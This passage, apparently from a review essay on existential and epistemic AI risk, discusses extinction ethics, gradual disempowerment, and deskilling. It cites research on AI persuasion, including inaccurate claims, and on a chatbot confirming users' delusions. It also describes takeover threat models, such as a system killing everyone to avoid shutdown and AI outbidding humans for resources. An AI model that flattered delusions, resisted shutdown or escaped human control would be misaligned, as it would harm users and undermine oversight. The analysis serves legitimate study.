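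Sienicki and Sienicki offer a test for whether a civilisation-scale disaster is existential. It is not existential if people survive, if they keep or can restore enough of civilisation for a viable future, and if they keep or can regain a meaningful say in that future. Recovery does not have to bring back today's institutions or technology. For Sienicki and Sienicki, neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimate of the chances of recovery shows that a collapse is permanent. An assessor has to explain why restoration would stay out of reach. Bostrom asks for the same explanation, since he would expect even a completely ruined civilisation to rebuild eventually. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an argument that unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

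The test has no numerical thresholds, and nobody could ever observe that a loss was permanent, so it depends on prediction. It does stop an assessor from treating evidence of a terrible disaster as evidence of an existential one. Sienicki and Sienicki also put the distinction into a formula:

P(existential) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a disaster)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if a civilisation-scale disaster happens. If we invent figures of 10 per cent for the chance of disaster and 95 per cent for Q, the disaster route contributes a risk of 0.5 per cent. The last term covers losses that happen without a disaster. An assessor who looks only for disasters is treating that term as zero, perhaps unintentionally.

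### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument that extinction is uniquely bad comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

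Derek Parfit claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. If only deaths mattered, he would be wrong. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add 80 million. His argument therefore needs several further premises, any of which critics can reject.

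The argument assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people would rebuild. If they couldn't, humanity would lose its future in that war too, and the main difference from a war that killed everyone would be the extra 80 million deaths. That assumption is fairly safe if researchers are right that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely.

The argument also assumes that the future would be long. Parfit points out that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Bostrom calculates that a sustained population of a billion people over that time would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, more than a million for each person alive now. But humanity might not survive that long. Bostrom calls estimates of a 10 to 20 per cent existential risk this century fairly typical. If humanity ran a 15 per cent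 risk of extinction in every century, it would last about seven centuries on average. The argument therefore holds only if the risk falls far below that level and stays low.

People have reason to regret the loss of the future only if they expect that future to be good. Grey and Segerie describe bad futures that contain far more suffering than all of history so far, perhaps because somebody has created trillions of artificial minds that can suffer.

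The most disputed premise is that it is bad if good lives never happen, even though nobody exists to miss them. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) note in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that on some ethical theories extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. Whether never being born can harm anyone is a separate question about future generations. The final premise is that the value of the missing lives can be added together. Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists.

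Some people might instead reach Parfit's conclusion because extinction would mean losing all human progress. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, this was one of the reasons people endorsed most strongly. It would be a loss even if we owe the unborn nothing, and killing 99 per cent of people might not cause it. But lost progress is much harder to measure than lost lives, and it doesn't obviously outweigh 7.92 billion deaths.

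### What people think of extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put Parfit's question to the public. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. They then asked people who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. They counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

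Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" if it survived. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

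| Sample | Basic question | Zebras | Sterilisation | Reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| US public (855 people) | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students (196 people) | 37 | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77 |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71 people) | 86 | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95 |

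Parfit's prediction about most people was correct. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken that focus, and they raised the percentages, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance.

Neglect of the long term can't be the whole explanation, because even after an explicit reminder about it, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. They may have doubted that the future would be good, since many more people found extinction uniquely bad when told that the future would be wonderful. An earlier survey by the same researchers also suggests this doubt, as Americans on average expected the future to be roughly as good as the present.

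More recent surveys found a similar pattern. About two-thirds of American and 70 per cent of Chinese participants told Coleman and colleagues that extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. When asked only about extinction, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that preventing it should be society's highest priority. Another American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

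None of this settles whether Parfit was right. But ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by the current values of society, and an assessor would have trouble using those values to justify a separate top grade for extinction, so the grade would have to be justified by argument instead.

### Losing control without a massacre

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power or even malfunctioning. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems can't run without people who are reasonably well and willing to work. If AI can do the work instead, people lose that protection.

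Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies that use them will outcompete companies that insist on human staff. Wages then fall, and people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Companies then produce for whoever still has money, which may increasingly mean businesses run by AI.

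Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideas can get. AI systems that write, spread and select ideas would remove this limit, because an idea could thrive without human followers. A small example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and researchers found that other companies' models could easily take on the same character.

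Because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, governments can't antagonise these people too much. Soldiers, for example, can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to draft new laws and interpret existing ones.

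If the state supported people who lost their wages, it would protect them economically but weaken their position in politics. They would depend on the government's payments at a time when the government, which used to depend on their taxes, needed them less than ever.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could eventually lead to human extinction.

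Critics object that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and leaves out the protests, political movements and conflicts that new technologies provoke. People also react to what they expect from AI, so the backlash could come long before the loss of control. There are already signs of a backlash. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 57 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, though much of that opposition may be about electricity bills, which worried 77 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance too, but think competition would defeat it, because companies and states that held back would lose to those that didn't.

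A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), replies that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax and redistribute the proceeds. This is a good answer as long as officials and police have reason to obey voters. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers what happens when they no longer do. Laws could protect people who had no leverage left, but someone would have to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is an AI system, people's safety depends on whether that system cares about them. The paper grants that economic growth makes humans cheaper to satisfy, but notes that AI systems could still outbid them for land and energy.

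The argument is strongest on relative disempowerment, which at least has a historical precedent. Rentier states are some evidence that citizens can lose political influence when the government doesn't need their taxes. But many of these states also give people money to keep them loyal, so they are much weaker evidence that people would go hungry. The argument that disempowerment would be permanent is also weak, because it relies largely on the prediction that AI-run security forces could foresee and prevent any uprising. That is plausible for a single state, but less plausible for all states at the same time and forever.

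It is unclear whether relative disempowerment harms anyone. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never falls. On the comparative account of harm, people who are richer and healthier than they would otherwise have been are harmed only if steering their own future is part of a good life. Otherwise they are unharmed but at risk, because nothing would protect them if the systems they depend on stopped providing for them.

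### One blow or many small ones

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". Many AI scenarios fit this description. In a famous one from Bostrom, somebody tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. Kasirzadeh calls the idea behind such scenarios the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI-related harms build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

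Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which convincing fakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments keep everyone under surveillance, and trust has broken down. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is existential alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with, and a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes collapse.

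The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that the accumulative route is coherent but not how likely it is. Jedlička's objection applies here too, because societies often react to a series of crises by repairing whatever keeps breaking. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the collapse would be unrecoverable, since a weakened society may still be able to rebuild.

Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both are slow. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everybody would notice. In the relative version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions keep working, perhaps better than ever, and there might never be a day when anyone could say that control had been lost.

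Both are a problem for frameworks that grade one incident at a time. An assessor could correctly rate every event leading up to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes and still miss the danger. Testing individual models wouldn't reveal it either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

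### A loss that people choose

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping human control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. For example, they say people should drive far less if driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

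Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea terrible.

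Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro writes in Newsweek that Amodei rejects letting AI govern society, but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. The executives may disagree less than it seemed from the headlines, since none of them publicly defended government by AI.

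But suppose a large majority votes to let AI systems make the important decisions, the systems govern well, and nobody can reverse the vote. Neither the comparative account nor Shiffrin's easily implies that the people who voted in favour are harmed. On the comparative account, they are harmed only if their lives go worse than they would have under human government, and we have assumed that they mostly don't. On Shiffrin's account, harm involves a conflict with a person's will, and these people got what they wanted.

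A future that people choose can still be harmful, though, because they may choose badly. In 2002 Bostrom considered the extreme case of humanity deciding to commit collective suicide. He wrote that this should count as an existential disaster only if people were mistaken in thinking it better not to exist. By 2013 he was counting every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, while allowing that some might be relatively benign according to some theories of value. Ord's book also counts as existential catastrophes some futures that people want but are wrong to want, such as one in which humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

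It is also unclear who would choose. The minority who voted against the handover and everyone born later would lose control without consenting. In practice there might be no vote. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions delegating one decision after another because the automated system seems more reliable. Each choice may be reasonable, yet together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. A hospital that agrees to let AI read its scans has not agreed to the other delegations.

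The best test of whether delegating decisions to AI is an existential loss is whether people can take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki say that it is not an existential loss as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A city that lets driverless cars take over its streets can bring back human drivers, with some difficulty, as long as people still know how to drive. A country that hands its courts, police and legislature to systems nobody understands might be unable to reverse the decision.

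John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. An irreversible handover of control to AI raises the same objection for a whole society. Even if it went well for centuries, people would have no means of correcting it if it later went wrong. This is a good reason for a framework to list permanent loss of control as a harm, whether or not people chose it. A reversible handover is better treated as a hazard, which an assessor can monitor by checking whether people could still take back control.

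If AI systems would always make better decisions than humans, then insisting on the power to overrule them would sometimes lead to deaths. Grey and Segerie add that people could be safe and comfortable under such systems and still feel that their lives had no purpose, which a right to overrule the systems wouldn't fix.

### Whose idea of potential?

Most definitions of existential catastrophe depend on the word "potential", and people disagree about what humanity's potential is. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, relies on a moral worldview that few people share and mixes the study of extinction with controversial claims about what the long-term future should contain. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of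 extinction, and they wanted the public to have more say in the resulting policies.

Bostrom's definitions support the charge. In 2002 he defined one class of existential disaster as humanity surviving but never developing into "posthumanity". In 2013 he wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Many people would be content for their descendants to remain human, and some religious traditions would require it. By Bostrom's definition, a stable, happy society that permanently rejected such changes could belong in the same category as a lifeless world.

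One reply is that nobody can call a future bad without making a value judgement. Bostrom acknowledges this, and presents his assumptions about the value of lives as simplifications that others can relax. The safety engineers' list also depends on values, but almost everyone agrees that a poisoned stream counts as harm, while there is no such agreement about posthumanity.

A better reply is that uncertainty about values is a reason to avoid existential catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that because we may be badly confused about what is ultimately worth wanting, we should preserve our ability to work it out and steer toward it. Ord similarly treats humanity's potential as the range of futures still open to it. People who disagree about the ideal society can all want to keep the chance of building theirs. This is a strong reason to avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment, which close off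 nearly every option. The case against stagnation is weaker, because a society that gives up a technology may be protecting other options, and someone still has to decide which options matter most.

The criticism therefore affects the three outcomes differently. An assessor can define extinction without any theory of potential. Defining unrecoverable collapse requires a view about what makes a civilisation viable, and defining disempowerment requires a view about which kinds of influence matter and whose influence counts, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. A framework could name all three outcomes directly and leave out "potential". It would then exclude Bostrom's example of a contented world that never reaches technological maturity, but a regulator would struggle to explain to the people in that world how they had been harmed.

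## Epistemic harm

People can keep control of their future only if they can find out what is happening to them. Writers use the term "epistemic harm" for at least five kinds of damage to this ability, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

| Kind of epistemic harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Someone believes something untrue | A chatbot convinces a man that his neighbours are spying on him |
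| Lost skill of judgement | Someone becomes worse at working things out unaided | A doctor who has relied on AI misses more growths without it |
| Lost trust in shared sources | People stop believing sources that deserve belief | Voters dismiss a genuine recording as a fake |
| Narrowing of ideas | People come across fewer of the facts and views that exist | Millions of pupils learn the same three causes of the First World War |
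| Wrong done to a knower | Someone unfairly loses standing as a source of knowledge, or lacks the concepts to explain their own experience | A nurse discounts a patient's account of her pain because of her accent |

These harms can occur separately. The pupils may have learned nothing false, the doctor can lose a skill without forming a false belief, and the patient may know exactly what is wrong with her.

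### False beliefs and the means of correcting them

A false belief is usually the easiest of these to repair. If a chatbot tells a forager that a poisonous mushroom is edible, he may still find out in time from a field guide or an expert. But if the publisher used the same chatbot to write the field guide and the last local expert has retired, he has no way of discovering this mistake or the next one.

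Good judgement, trustworthy sources and a wide range of ideas all help people correct false beliefs. Damage to these is more serious than a typical false belief because it lets many false beliefs last and makes other kinds of harm harder to notice.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues developed the concept of epistemic security to address this concern in *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies* (2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute. A society is epistemically secure if it can reliably protect the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess information. The threats include adversaries who spread falsehoods on purpose and "blunderers" who spread them in good faith. People also receive more information than they can attend to, settle into closed communities, and struggle to tell which sources to trust.

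Epistemic security depends mainly on whether people could get reliable information and act on it together in an emergency such as a pandemic. An epistemically secure society would still contain plenty of false beliefs.

Protecting the means of correcting false beliefs is a better aim for policy than reducing the number of false beliefs. A government that tried to prevent false beliefs directly would have to decide what was true, and could do great damage if it decided wrongly. But the means of correction are harder to measure than beliefs, and the largest experiments have measured beliefs.

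### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 AI models. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

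A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 12 points. Tailoring arguments to individuals, which many commentators had feared, added less than one point. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made more difference, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

However, many of the claims were wrong. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of them and rated 81 per cent as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78 per cent under other instructions but only 62 per cent when the model was told to concentrate on facts. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for an average combination.

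The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to fit more than 25 checkable claims into a short conversation may run out of accurate ones.

There is good evidence that AI can also persuade people with the truth. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading.

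In both sets of experiments, AI changed people's minds largely by producing relevant factual claims quickly. People can end up better or worse informed depending on whether those claims are true, so changing their minds is not an epistemic harm in itself.

It is less certain how much these results matter outside experiments. A month after talking to GPT-4o, British participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect, which is a lot for such a short conversation. But the researchers had paid them to take part, and few voters may want to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for nine minutes.

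AI has since overtaken the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Smaller models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Laws against manipulation would therefore have to cover more than a few large companies.

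### Chatbots that agree too readily

The AI in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds, but in ordinary conversations a chatbot may do more harm by agreeing with what people already suspect.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs about reality. Severe cases included those in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

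About 0.076 per cent of conversations, or one in 1,300, were severe cases. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief.

Users often asked Claude to confirm a suspicion they already had. Claude did so emphatically, and the users built on its answer. Claude seldom invented the belief itself. Some users became convinced that relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of the users who acted on distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

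Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so a company that relied on such ratings could unintentionally make its chatbot more likely to confirm delusions.

On the comparative account, the study can't show how much harm Claude did, because someone with a persecution delusion might have believed it just as firmly without a chatbot. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow people to find out. They found that worrying conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause could be a change in who gave feedback.

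### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it.

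That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, gives it as 6 per cent, which makes it sound much smaller. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals could explain the result. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs further testing.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same thing. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the table gives the percentage in which they found a growth.

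| Doctors | Growths counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study (19) | Adenomas | 28.4 | not compared | 22.4 |
| Norwegian study, experienced (6) | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norwegian study, inexperienced (7) | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group once the AI was gone. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study as similarly reassuring.

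The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, because its margin of error includes a fall of up to about a quarter in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp. The study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI's largest absolute benefit was in finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, so doctors could have got worse at finding those without affecting the Norwegian figures. The two studies suggest that deskilling is possible but not inevitable.

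It is also debatable whether losing a skill is a harm. In the same randomised trial, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Patients may be better off with a less skilled doctor who always has AI than with a more skilled one who never does. Sharma and colleagues compare this kind of loss to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which they don't consider disempowering.

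The comparison works only when people don't need the old skill to check the new tool. A doctor who can no longer find an adenoma unaided will find it hard to notice that the AI has missed one. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

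The *International AI Safety Report* treats such losses as a threat to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. It describes a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. The study can't show whether AI use lowered the scores, since people who dislike careful thinking may use AI more. The report says that there is little long-term evidence and that companies give researchers limited access to data on how people use their systems. It describes the idea that individual losses could add up to wider damage to institutions as highly speculative.

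Students could be at greater risk than doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which some people wrote essays with an AI model and others wrote unaided. Most of the AI users later could not quote from their own essays. When they had to write without AI, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence, because the study was small, short and done in a laboratory.

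There is better evidence that AI helps beginners while they are using it. Kallel and El Louadi also cite a field study in which customer-support staff resolved problems faster with AI, with most of the gains going to less experienced workers. The study doesn't show whether the workers learned anything lasting. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did better with AI, but kept no clear advantage after losing access to it.

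On the comparative account, AI harms a student if she learns less with it than she would have without it. An assessor who looks only for a decline in her knowledge would miss this harm, because she may still have learned something.

### Trust in shared sources

People can check very little for themselves, so they rely on newspapers, courts, scientists and recordings. AI can weaken their trust in these sources without changing anyone's mind about a particular fact. Once people know that AI can fake a video, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

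In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal, and some then saw the politician's false denial. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally failed when they had watched a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

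A decline in trust is not always harmful. A reader who stops believing a website that prints invented quotations is better informed. A survey showing that people trust the news less is therefore weak evidence of epistemic harm unless it also shows that they distrust reliable sources. The worst outcome is that people can no longer tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and treat them all with the same suspicion.

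### A narrower range of ideas

Even reliable sources can leave people poorly informed if they all give the same few answers. The researcher Andrew Peterson calls this danger knowledge collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of it as a "progressive narrowing" of the information available to people. According to the paper, similar answers are not a problem in themselves but become one when a few AI models answer most people's questions, because those models also influence which subjects the public thinks about.

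Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied AI answers are. They asked 27 AI systems about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic, and divided the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims. They then grouped claims that meant the same thing and calculated

diversity = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The result can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A system that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, it scores only about 1.2.

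Among the models tested, diversity rose substantially from late 2022 to 2025, which counts against the most pessimistic forecasts. But every system was less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Letting a model consult search results before answering increased diversity, though more for some countries than for others. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. On topics about particular countries, the models' built-in knowledge matched the English Wikipedia better than the Wikipedia in the local language.

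The formula treats true and false claims alike, so a system could raise its score by making things up. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by considering only valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning. They found that leading models often repeated a few standard answers even when many others were valid.

Even if AI systems give a narrow range of answers, people's ideas may not have narrowed. A student who would otherwise have read only the first search result, for example, might learn more from a chatbot. To find out whether people's ideas have narrowed, researchers would have to compare what people know and discuss, as well as what AI systems produce.

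### A model of knowledge collapse

Economists use "knowledge collapse" for a different process, in which people stop producing the knowledge that everyone relies on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen.

The model has two types of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, just as symptoms mean little to a doctor who knows nothing about diseases.

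When people make an effort to learn about a problem of their own, they also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug, for example, may post the solution online. The programmer gets the full benefit of fixing the bug but almost none of the benefit to future readers. People therefore make less effort than would be best for society, even without AI.

AI in the model gives people accurate advice about their own case. This makes their decisions better today, but it also gives them less reason to make an effort, so they add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile, the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. The stock of general knowledge, X, develops according to

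1/Xₙₑₓₜ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes.

The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding, which economists call the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of 4 means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 per cent. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. The critical value in the model is 4 because the two exponents are equal at that elasticity.

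If the stock of knowledge, X, halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort falls only to half, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

If the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can maintain it as long as AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge collapses no matter how much society starts with. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge doesn't collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, under a technical condition, long-run welfare may rise at first as AI becomes more accurate, but it falls once AI is accurate enough.

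Acemoglu and colleagues consider two remedies. A regulator could make AI advice less accurate so that people keep learning, or society could get better at pooling what people discover. The second is much more attractive, because a regulator who degraded a medical AI would harm identifiable patients now to protect a stock of knowledge that nobody can measure well.

Kallel and El Louadi accept that the model describes a credible danger but question its assumptions. Nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on, and it probably differs between fields. Professional standards could keep doctors studying even when AI makes study less rewarding. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems, and so add more to general knowledge than before.

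Acemoglu and colleagues also assume, in the main version of their model, that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in some fields, and they mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension, they allow AI to generate knowledge without human effort. Some general knowledge then survives a collapse, but the danger remains unless AI can fully replace human effort. If it can, the problem becomes people's dependence on AI to produce knowledge, rather than a lack of it.

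The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The model predicts such a decline, but programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, in which case the knowledge would still exist but fewer people could use it.

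Newer models make the outcome depend on how people and AI learn from each other.

- Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study AI that gathers people's beliefs and feeds them back. If it updates too quickly, no way of training it reliably improves learning in a broad range of settings. Several specialised systems do better than one global system, which always makes learning worse in at least one respect.
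- *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, an old puzzle about why cheap copying need not make a population better off. Copiers save effort but depend on others to find out when the world has changed. Adding AI did not remove the paradox. It disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying had failed.
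- The same paper describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which AI becomes less useful as more people use it. Welfare can fall below its level before AI.

In all of these models, a society is safer if some people keep learning independently and the rest can benefit from what they find. None of the models predicts that a collapse will happen.

### Wrongs done to someone as a knower

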